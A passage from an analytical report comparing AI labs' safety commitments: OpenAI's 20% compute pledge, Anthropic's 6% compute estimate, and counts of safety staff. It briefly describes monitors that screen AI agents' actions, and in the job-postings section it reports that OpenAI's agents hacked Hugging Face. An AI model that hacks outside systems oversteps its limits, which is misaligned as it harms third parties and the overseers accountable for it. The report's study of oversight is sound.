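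The 1–2% estimate is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the narrowest version of its promise. The four people compared the team's resources with the company's compute, presumably at the time, but the pledge covered only the smaller amount secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had doubled by the spring of 2024, 1–2% of the new total would be 2–4% of the old one, which is still below 5% a year, but not by much at the upper end. The estimate is also consistent with a schedule that gave the team very little compute in its first year and more later. Compute used by any other teams working on aligning superintelligence would also count toward the pledge.

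The age of the team's chips, by contrast, would lower its share of computing power if the 1–2% refers to the number of chips. If those chips ran at a third of the speed of the rest, a team with 2% of the chips would have had about 0.7% of the computing power. The New Yorker's sources did not specify whether they were counting chips, chip-hours or operations.

1–2% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending would be $68 million to $136 million a year, or $2.7 million to $5.4 million for each of the 25 team members. An even yearly share of a $1 billion pledge would have been $10 million each. If Murati called the commitment unrealistic, she may have had a point. A group that small might have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips well in its first year, and reserving them would have held back the products that were supposed to pay for more chips. But the team asked for more compute than it got,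 so a lack of demand does not explain the shortfall.

### OpenAI's replies

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts on X, thanking him and writing that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. The pledge had been for research on future systems, but Kahn took their reply to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing the models it was developing and less into theoretical work on making future ones safe.

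In a letter of 22 July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. They asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it would actually devote.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to give 20% of its compute to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He said OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. His answer on the pledge did not include any steps or a percentage. The next day, Altman posted that "as we said last july" OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company (NDTV, 2024).

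| Statement | Share | Of what | For what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% | compute secured to date | aligning superintelligence | within four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | at least 20% | compute that OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | over several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | at least 20% | "the computing resources" | safety efforts across the company | no date |

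Critics accused OpenAI of rewriting the pledge. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives some support to its position on who was to receive the compute. The change of purpose is harder to defend, because in 2023 OpenAI had set the new research apart from its everyday safety work. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include that everyday work and much else that the company would have paid for anyway.

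Altman's broader wording is easier to satisfy because compute for monitoring could count towards the pledge. In 2026, OpenAI estimated that a new system for monitoring its models adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the pledge. In the model with 2.4-fold growth, monitoring that used 6% of OpenAI's compute in the fourth year would by itself supply the full 0.8 units, without any research on superintelligence.

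Altman also left out that the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, so his followers could read the post as promising a fifth of all its compute, including any it acquired later. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024) instead understated the pledge, reporting the share as "up to 20%" when OpenAI had promised at least 20%.

By 2026, Altman was describing the company's plans more loosely. According to Tech Brew, he told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If safety-adjacent work counts, almost any large AI company could claim to spend 20% of its compute on safety.

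### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Several former OpenAI insiders have since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission, which went to trial in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, because this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The trial was therefore unlikely to settle how much compute the team had received.

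Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company's focus shifted from research toward commercial products while she was there. She said OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without work like that of the safety teams. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed large amounts of compute but said that the mission did not necessarily need it. She was speaking about compute in general and did not say how much alignment research requires.

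The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, when OpenAI closed her own team. Kahn's date of May 2024 is more reliable because he reported the Superalignment team's closure days after it happened.

Sutskever told the court that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision", CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported. He did not blame compute for his departure, so his resignation is weak evidence about the pledge, unlike Leike's, which came with a public complaint about compute.

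The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The lawsuit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict is not evidence of whether the company kept its promise on compute.

### Pledges without a total, a schedule or an auditor

OpenAI pledged a percentage of its compute but did not specify what total the percentage applied to or when it would provide the compute. If the company's compute tripled every year, the pledge could therefore mean anything from 20% to 0.5% of its compute over four years. OpenAI also did not name anyone to check whether it kept the pledge. The public claim that it failed to deliver is based mostly on anonymous interviews, and the claim that it is delivering is based on its own assurances.

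A company can benefit from a pledge like this long before it provides much of the compute. Leike told The New Yorker that the 20% had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who stayed because of the promise had already decided to do so when the company began refusing requests for chips. OpenAI gained goodwill in July 2023, but it would provide most of the compute later, when safety work would have to compete with other uses for the chips. It faced no set penalty for falling short.

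A pledge that outsiders could check might specify a minimum number of chip-hours each quarter, on a stated type of chip and for a defined kind of research. But nobody in 2023 could know how much compute alignment researchers could use well in 2026, and chips reserved for a project that wasn't ready would sit idle. A share of each quarter's research compute would adapt better to growth, but outsiders could check it only if the company also published the total. In either case, an independent reviewer would need to see the usage records and decide which projects count.

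OpenAI has recently given outsiders more access. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. They do not cover how the company divides its compute, which proposals for audited disclosure would address. Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards among AI developers but did not mention the 20% pledge.

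The pledge's four years end in July 2027. At 2.4-fold growth, OpenAI could still meet the narrowest reading of the pledge by giving superintelligence alignment about 1% of its compute in the final year. Unless OpenAI publishes the amount and how it was calculated, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met the pledge.

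## Anthropic's 2026 figure: 6% of research compute in one week

Anthropic's figure is an estimate of compute it had already used, whereas OpenAI's 20% was a promise about compute it would provide later. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, and about 12% of the compute for research led by AI instead of people. Because Anthropic gave a total and dates, its estimate is much easier to interpret than OpenAI's pledge. However, the estimate is self-reported, and two news outlets misreported it in different ways.

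### What Anthropic counted

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post suggesting that AI companies could report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. Compute figures could help with that, because companies might agree to reserve some compute for safety work or limit how much AI agents can use for research. The 6% reflects a period when companies had not coordinated on a slower pace, and Anthropic expects its numbers to change if they do.

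Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability (examining a model's inner workings to explain its behaviour) and evaluations as examples of the safety work counted in the 6%. The examples don't include safeguard classifiers or security.

The figure probably excludes most of the compute used by safeguard classifiers, because they run mainly on serving compute. Experiments to build better classifiers use research compute, so the figure may include them. Security relies mainly on staff, so including it would probably not change the percentage much.

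Monitoring of Anthropic's own AI agents is harder to classify. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform, and a monitoring system screened every action before an agent carried it out. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, states that the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, which comes to at least 21,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand and that about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers.

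It is unclear from press accounts of the disclosure whether the 6% includes this monitoring. There is a good case for counting it, because it is safety work and the agents it covers are doing research. OpenAI has estimated that its own monitoring system adds 20% to the compute used for agents' inference. At that rate, if inference for Anthropic's agents took 10% of its R&D compute, monitoring would take another 2%, a third as much as all the safety work Anthropic reported.

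They also don't specify who or what sorted the work. Business Today mentions that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, which suggests AI had a part in at least some of the measurements, but not necessarily in this one. The method affects the result. Counting everything the safety teams ran would miss safety experiments by other teams and include any general engineering the safety teams did. Sorting job by job would avoid both errors, but a person or a model would have to judge the purpose of each job.

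### Work that helps both safety and capability

Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. For example, a hypothetical company uses 100 units of R&D compute, with 6 going to projects that mainly help safety, 10 to projects that help both equally, and 84 to projects that mainly help capability. Under Anthropic's rule, the company's safety share is 6%, but it would be 16% if the 10 shared units were counted as safety work.

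| Treatment of the 10 mixed units | Safety share of R&D compute |
|---|---|
| All counted as capability (Anthropic's rule) | 6% |
| Half counted as safety | 11% |
| All counted as safety | 16% |

The gap depends on the amount of mixed work. If Anthropic had only 1 unit of it, the share would be at most 7%, and the rule would make little difference.

The rule also applies only when a project is equally useful for safety and capability, so one that was 60% useful for safety and 40% useful for capability would presumably count entirely as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard format for such disclosures in which any work with a positive effect on capability counts as capability. Some of Anthropic's 6% would probably count as capability under that format.

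Drawing the line this strictly makes sense when the aim is to slow AI development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability than let capability work escape a limit. A company facing such a limit would have a reason to relabel its projects, and a strict rule makes that harder.

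But a rule designed to limit capability work isn't necessarily the best one for measuring how much compute safety takes. Much of the human-feedback training in InstructGPT would probably count as capability work under either rule because it made the model more useful, even though it also made it more truthful. Anthropic's 6% is therefore a conservative estimate of all the research compute that benefits safety. It may not be a conservative estimate of the compute that a company with no interest in safety would not have funded, because such a company might well fund some interpretability research to find faults in its products and some evaluations to measure its progress.

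### The 12% for AI-led research

The second figure means that safety projects took about 12% of the compute used for AI-led research, not 12% of all research compute. The same post reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research in August. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that AI "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The 26% is a share of work rather than compute, so it can't be multiplied by the 12%.

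The two compute figures do put a limit on how much compute AI-led research used. If AI-led research is a part of R&D compute and takes a fraction a of it, the safety share of the remaining R&D compute is

(6% − 12% × a) ÷ (1 − a)

| AI-led research as a share of R&D compute | Safety share of the remaining R&D compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0% |

A share can't be negative, so AI-led research took at most about half of R&D compute. The 12% almost certainly refers to this research, although Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) applies it to research done "with the help of" AI agents. AI helped in some way with more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, and that work is unlikely to have used less than half of the research compute.

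Large training runs may explain the difference, so it doesn't show that Claude puts more effort into safety than Anthropic's staff do. Suppose that out of 100 units of R&D compute, 50 go to large training runs that people direct and 50 go to smaller experiments, and that 6 of the units for smaller experiments go to safety. Safety then takes 6% of all R&D compute and 12% of the compute for smaller experiments. If AI leads a typical selection of the smaller experiments and none of the large runs, safety also takes 12% of the compute for AI-led work. These match the figures Anthropic published, even though AI doesn't favour safety in this example. For the same reason, the overall share need not rise towards 12% as AI leads more of the research.

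### How the press misreported the figures

Soni correctly reads 6% as safety's share of the computing power used for AI research, and 12% as its share of the computing power used for research done by AI itself. Infobae's first article, Business Today and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* give the same reading.

In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that Anthropic devoted "between 6 to 12% of its computing resources" to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This combines two shares of different totals into a single range and drops the restriction to R&D compute. It also replaces safety work with monitoring, perhaps because the same post covered the monitoring of agents, although the figures include alignment research and interpretability.

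The error over the total makes Anthropic's safety compute look up to three times as large as it was. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and 12% of that is about $1.07 billion. Tom's Hardware attributes at least $5.93 billion of that cost to training, research and internal use, and 6% of $5.93 billion is about $356 million.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gets the 6% right but wrongly presents the 12% as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, which would make the 12% unrelated to safety. The mistake is hard to spot because AI-led research could have taken 12% of R&D compute without contradicting the limit of about half. The article appeared in late October, more than five weeks after the correct reports.

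### One company and one week

One week's safety share is weak evidence of the share for a whole year, because research compute goes to different projects at different times. Suppose a developer runs safety projects at a steady 6 units a week out of 100. In a week before a model's release, extra evaluations might add 3 units and displace other research, raising the share to 9%. If the developer rents another 50 units for a large training run after those evaluations end, the share drops to 4%. A reader who saw only those two figures would think the developer had cut its safety programme by more than half, although its regular safety projects used 6 units a week throughout.

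Anthropic also chose which week to report and published the result two months later, so it could have picked a flattering one. There is no sign that it did, and a company trying to impress the public would probably not have published 6% when its main rival had promised 20%. The bigger weakness is that a figure for one week can't show a trend. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Safety compute would have had to grow just as fast to keep the same share, and the July figure doesn't show whether it did.

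Compute is an incomplete measure of safety work. Anthropic points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, and says that such research usually needs less compute than training very large models. This is a fair objection to treating the 6% as a measure of the company's priorities. If each safety researcher used a quarter as much compute as each capability researcher, a 6% share of compute would correspond to about 20% of the researchers.

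The objection has limits, though, since some safety research may use little compute because the company gave it little. People who knew the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team said it asked for more compute than it got. A percentage of compute doesn't show whether safety research needed little or was given little. A count of the requests from safety teams that a company refused would help, but Anthropic's three proposed measurements don't include one.

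### As a share of all compute

Anthropic's total is R&D compute, so its 6% becomes smaller as a share of everything the company runs. The conversion is

safety share of all compute = 6% × R&D compute's share of all compute

If R&D takes 70% of all compute, 6% of research compute is 4.2% of the total. The 70% is an assumption, but in Tom's Hardware's figures for the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use made up 66% to 73% of compute spending, depending on the cost of free access to Claude. The R&D share could be lower, because internal use may include use by staff outside research.

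| Assumed R&D share of all compute | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6% |
| 66% | 4.0% |
| 70% | 4.2% |
| 73% | 4.4% |

The conversion combines figures from different periods, because the accounts end two weeks before the measured week begins. It also leaves out the safeguard classifiers that run while Claude serves customers. If those used another 2% of all compute, for example, safety would account for 6.2% of the total, assuming a 70% R&D share.

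As a share of all compute, Anthropic's 6% is closer to OpenAI's 20% than it appears. OpenAI's pledge comes to between 2% and 5.3% of all its compute over four years if the company provides a fifth of its July 2023 compute every year, and Anthropic's 4.2% is within that range. The comparison slightly favours Anthropic because its figure covers several kinds of safety research, not only work on superintelligence. However, Anthropic's figure is for compute it reported using, while OpenAI has only promised the compute.

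If the July share of 6% held throughout the first half of the year, it came to about $14 million a week, out of $5.93 billion for the half-year. The Superalignment team's reported 1–2% of OpenAI's compute would have been worth $1.3 million to $2.6 million a week at 2024 spending. Much of the gap comes from Anthropic's larger compute bill and from counting safety work across a whole company instead of one team.

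Safety research may cost Anthropic more than the bill for the chips. The company says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so the chips used for safety research could have earned money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. At that rate, $356 million of safety compute could have brought in about $2.4 billion. This estimate is generous, since extra customers might have paid less than existing ones and some research chips may be poorly suited to serving. The other 94% of R&D compute could also have earned money this way, but that work is meant to produce models Anthropic can sell. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money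 and skilled researchers.

### Outside checks and other companies

Anthropic said in September that it planned to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor measurements such as these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. As of December 2026, no published check of the 6% figure by those evaluators was known.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it had access to information about training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not how much compute goes to safety. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating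 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that this review was separate from the planned work of the embedded evaluators.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, a developer can hold its safety share at 6% while safety falls further behind. That could happen because AI progresses fastest on work that is easy to check, and many alignment problems are hard to check, though METR did not test this.

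The review also shows how hard it is to verify such figures in public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Checking the 6% figure might require fewer redactions, because Anthropic has already published the result and a reviewer could confirm it without describing individual experiments. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer's judgement about which experiments were safety work.

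Soni reported that Anthropic would publish its measurements regularly, but no second compute figure was known as of December 2026. In early November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of AI progress at the company and on new safety and security measures, but he did not mention how Anthropic divides its compute. According to The Indian Express, the draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. A figure there would have been more credible than one in a blog post, because companies can be liable for false statements to investors.

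No comparable measurement from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI is publicly known. The day before Anthropic published its figures, OpenAI said it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six such reports. These may help outsiders judge the risks, but they don't show how much compute OpenAI uses to reduce them.

Even if another company published a percentage, it would be difficult to compare with Anthropic's without a shared method, as Anthropic acknowledges. In the invented example above, the same research programme gives 6%, 11% or 16% depending on how the developer counts mixed work. A rival that reported 10% under a looser rule could be using a smaller share of its compute for safety than Anthropic.

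## How many people work on safety at the leading companies

Anthropic argues that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, which is a reason to count staff as well as compute. Developers rarely give outsiders their safety headcounts, so outsiders have relied on LinkedIn profiles, court testimony, former employees' recollections and job advertisements. Published counts for OpenAI range from 15 people to about 200.

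### Olson's count of 373

The broadest count appeared in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, in which Olson (2026) argued that AI companies' staffing does not match their talk about safety. The full text, republished in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives a total of 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so the share working on safety was at most about 3.4%.

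The companies had declined to give Olson any staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who seemed to do safety work, including aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. The firm deliberately searched widely, looking at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

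This method can overcount or undercount safety staff. Bug bounty participants are often outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be full-time employees. Glass.ai also could not identify safety researchers who have no public profile or whose profile gives only a generic title, and Olson accepts that the count probably misses some relevant staff. Staff at one company may also describe their jobs more openly than staff at another, which would make their company look more committed to safety. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the four companies had 746, or 6.8% of the workforce.

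OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety work is spread across all its key teams.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. If 1,000 engineers each spent 5% of their time on safety, they would do the work of 50 full-time people, but a search for full-time safety staff would miss them all. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety* describes a safety review process that draws on research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff, most of whom presumably have other main duties. But the companies have an interest in reporting a high number, and they hold the personnel records that could settle the question.

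Olson also points out that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Anthropic's Claude models, and that about a dozen people formed the core team for DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, at a company of about 4,000. She offers these as signs that the companies' good works get more attention than staff. The protein example also suggests that important work may not need a large team, because about 0.3% of the workforce produced one of DeepMind's most important results. Headcount is therefore only a rough measure of effort and doesn't measure what a team achieves.

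### OpenAI's 200 and xAI's two or three

Anthropic's 119 is the only figure in the column for a single company. The other three companies account for the remaining 254 people, with no breakdown by company. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a curated news site, describes the total as if it combined "~200" people at OpenAI with two or three at xAI, but those two numbers come from other sources that used different definitions.

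The figure of 200 comes from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, who gave evidence in Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), Kolter listed these groups:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which handles OpenAI's framework for severe risks
- alignment, which helps train models to follow human values
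- model policy, which writes the specification of how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

He added that other teams had taken over some of the research of the closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

The figure of 200, given in court, is better evidence than a press officer's assurance of "large and growing" teams, but it is still a round number from a board member and covers a wide range of jobs. Assuming OpenAI had 4,000 to 6,000 employees at the time, 200 people would be 3.3% to 5% of them, which is close to Olson's average for the four companies.

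Glass.ai probably counted fewer than 200 safety staff at OpenAI, since OpenAI called the estimates too low. Its figure for DeepMind would then be higher than 51, which is what remains of its total after subtracting 119 for Anthropic, 200 for OpenAI and 3 for xAI.

In the Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite two unnamed people who said xAI's AI safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok, the company's chatbot.

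Comparing xAI's two or three people with 200 exaggerates the gap, because the 200 includes people who write behaviour policies and investigate misuse. Siddiqui and colleagues more fairly compare them with the "dozens" of staff on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. A small group of senior leaders at xAI also oversaw product safety and model behaviour, and the social network X had its own safety teams. The gap is still ten to one or more. Three people would make up 3.4% of xAI's workforce only if it had about 90 employees, but its human data team alone oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors" who labelled Grok's outputs.

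Former employees have given similar accounts. One claimed in an interview with The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This is an angry judgment rather than a headcount, and it can't be literally true of a company with any safety team.

The figure of two or three is also out of date. In early December 2025, three of the senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour at xAI announced that they were leaving. Soon afterwards Grok produced many sexualised images of real people, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. xAI then advertised new jobs on its safety team. The number of people it hired is not public.

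### Narrower counts

People who care mainly about the dangers of future AI systems count far fewer staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by that August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The group was similar in size to the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it. The departures included that team's two leaders and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

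Kokotajlo knew his colleagues and what they worked on, which gave him an advantage over anyone searching LinkedIn. But he gave the number four months after leaving, and he was a public critic of the company. His estimate also seems to follow one group of people over time, which would leave out new hires. If 14 of 30 researchers leave and the company hires 10 new ones, the original group shrinks by 47%, but the number of people doing the work falls only 13%, from 30 to 26. The loss of experience could still matter more than either percentage.

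His count left out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective ways of controlling those products, so the two kinds of work overlapped.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives an even smaller estimate of 15 full-time equivalents for OpenAI, compared with 30 at Google DeepMind and 604 in technical AI safety worldwide. The estimates are based partly on companies' research agendas and published work, and include only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. They leave out everyone who runs safeguards, writes policy or investigates misuse, and tend to miss people in fast-growing teams and those who work on safety part time.

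| Who was counted | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at four companies, March 2026 | 373 | Glass.ai's search of public profiles |
| Safety staff at Anthropic, March 2026 | 119 | the same search |
| Staff of all OpenAI's safety groups, 2026 | about 200 | Kolter's evidence in court |
| AGI safety staff at OpenAI before the 2024 departures | about 30 | Kokotajlo's estimate |
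| AGI safety staff left at OpenAI, August 2024 | about 16 | Kokotajlo's estimate |
| Technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 2025 | 15 | research agendas and outputs |
| Technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, 2025 | 30 | research agendas and outputs |
| xAI's AI safety team, most of 2025 | 2 or 3 | two unnamed people |

The increase from 16 to 200 comes mostly from a change of definition. The table is therefore not evidence that OpenAI hired many safety staff between 2024 and 2026, though it may well have done so.

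The definition also affects how serious a departure looks. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that their safety concerns were the reason, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. Three people are 1.5% of Kolter's 200 but would be 20% of a group of 15.

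### Reorganisations

Counting safety staff by team can be misleading when a company reorganizes. Kolter's spring 2026 list included OpenAI's preparedness team. By August, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said it still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A count by team would show a false loss if the members had moved to other teams and kept their duties, and it would miss a real loss if they had moved to product work while the team kept its name.

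OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive responsible for both research and safety was to take over, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Putting research and safety under one person might bring safety staff closer to the models they worry about, or make them easier to overrule. It also makes it harder for outsiders to tell safety staff from research staff, which was already difficult.

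Rosie Campbell testified that OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams by the end of 2024, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

Anthropic, by contrast, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in August 2026. Counting all of them as safety staff would raise the company's total from the 119 that Glass.ai had found to 269. But the six activities that this comparison treats as safety work include only some security work, and they exclude reliability work, which mostly keeps a service running, and privacy work, which protects customers' data. If a third of the engineers went to security, counting them would raise the total to 169. Even that figure depends on how long they stay, because 150 people working for three months do as much as about 38 people working for a year.

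Security staff are hard to classify in a count of safety staff because their work also protects trade secrets, so even a company with no interest in safety would want them. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the hiring of insider-threat specialists, reports that someone had recently found a recording device behind a television in an OpenAI executive meeting room. It also cites hiring figures from the recruitment data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic had 33 openings for these specialists in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI had 22, up from 9. If Anthropic filled all 33 and counted them as safety staff, its count of 119 would grow by 28%.

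### Publications

Another approach is to measure the share of each company's publications that are about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model used each title to assign probabilities to three topics: safety, capabilities and other. The study counted an item as safety if its safety probability was above one half, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

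The safety share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind. It fell clearly at Anthropic, which was the study's biggest surprise. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023, but also suggested that the share might have fallen simply because people building products such as Claude Code began to publish more while safety research held steady.

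The innocent explanation looks at least as likely. Anthropic publishes many of its alignment results on a separate website, which the study did not search. Titles are also weak evidence of what a paper contains, and rounding the probabilities discards some of that evidence. Ten titles that each have a 40% chance of being about safety should count as about four safety papers, but after rounding they count as none.

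A deeper problem is that companies choose what to publish. They keep methods for making models more capable secret for commercial reasons, but they can usually share safety research without helping rivals much, and they gain some goodwill by doing so. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 6 of them on safety, and publishes 5 of those 6 but only 10 of the other 94. Safety is then 6% of its research but 33% of its publications. DeepMind's safety share has a different, downward bias because the company publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with frontier language models. The study's author nonetheless thought DeepMind's share was closer than the other two to the true division of researchers' time, since a paper index is less selective than a company's front page.

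Publication shares may still be useful for following one company over time if its publishing habits stay the same, though Anthropic's apparently changed. The study also gives every publication equal weight, whether it is a short blog post or a paper that took twenty people a year.

### Job postings

Job postings are recent and public, and they show where a company wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the openings at several leading developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%, respectively, up sharply over the previous year.

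They did not report a share for safety, and it can't be worked out from the share for research. An interpretability researcher would probably be listed under research, but an engineer who builds safeguard classifiers might be listed under engineering, and a writer of usage rules under policy. The figures still give a sense of scale. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, which made up 3% of its listings. It therefore had roughly 700 openings in total, of which about 50 were for research of any kind.

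Job postings are a poor guide to the size of a company's safety team because they show only the roles it wants to fill. A count of postings would miss a stable team of 100 people with no vacancies but include 20 roles on a new team with no members. One posting may also lead to one hire, ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson note. Some hires only move people between developers. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI filled its post of head of preparedness with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic.

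Searching postings for the word "safety" adds a further error. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI advertised for people to explain its safety work to the public. One job was "strategic narrative and impact lead" on its Intelligence and Investigations team, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. This is communications work, though clear public explanations of safety measures have some value. Kolter's count of 200 included investigations teams, so a count like his might include such a job too.

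LinkedIn reported that AI safety vacancies across the whole labour market had risen 91% in a year, according to Glavcom's *Компанії різко збільшили попит на фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian article that relays Business Insider. The figure includes jobs at any company that uses AI, and the work ranges from research on model behaviour to checking that a business complies with its own safety rules. Vacancies for experts who help customers adopt AI grew by 226% over the same year, so safety jobs can almost double while becoming a smaller part of AI hiring.

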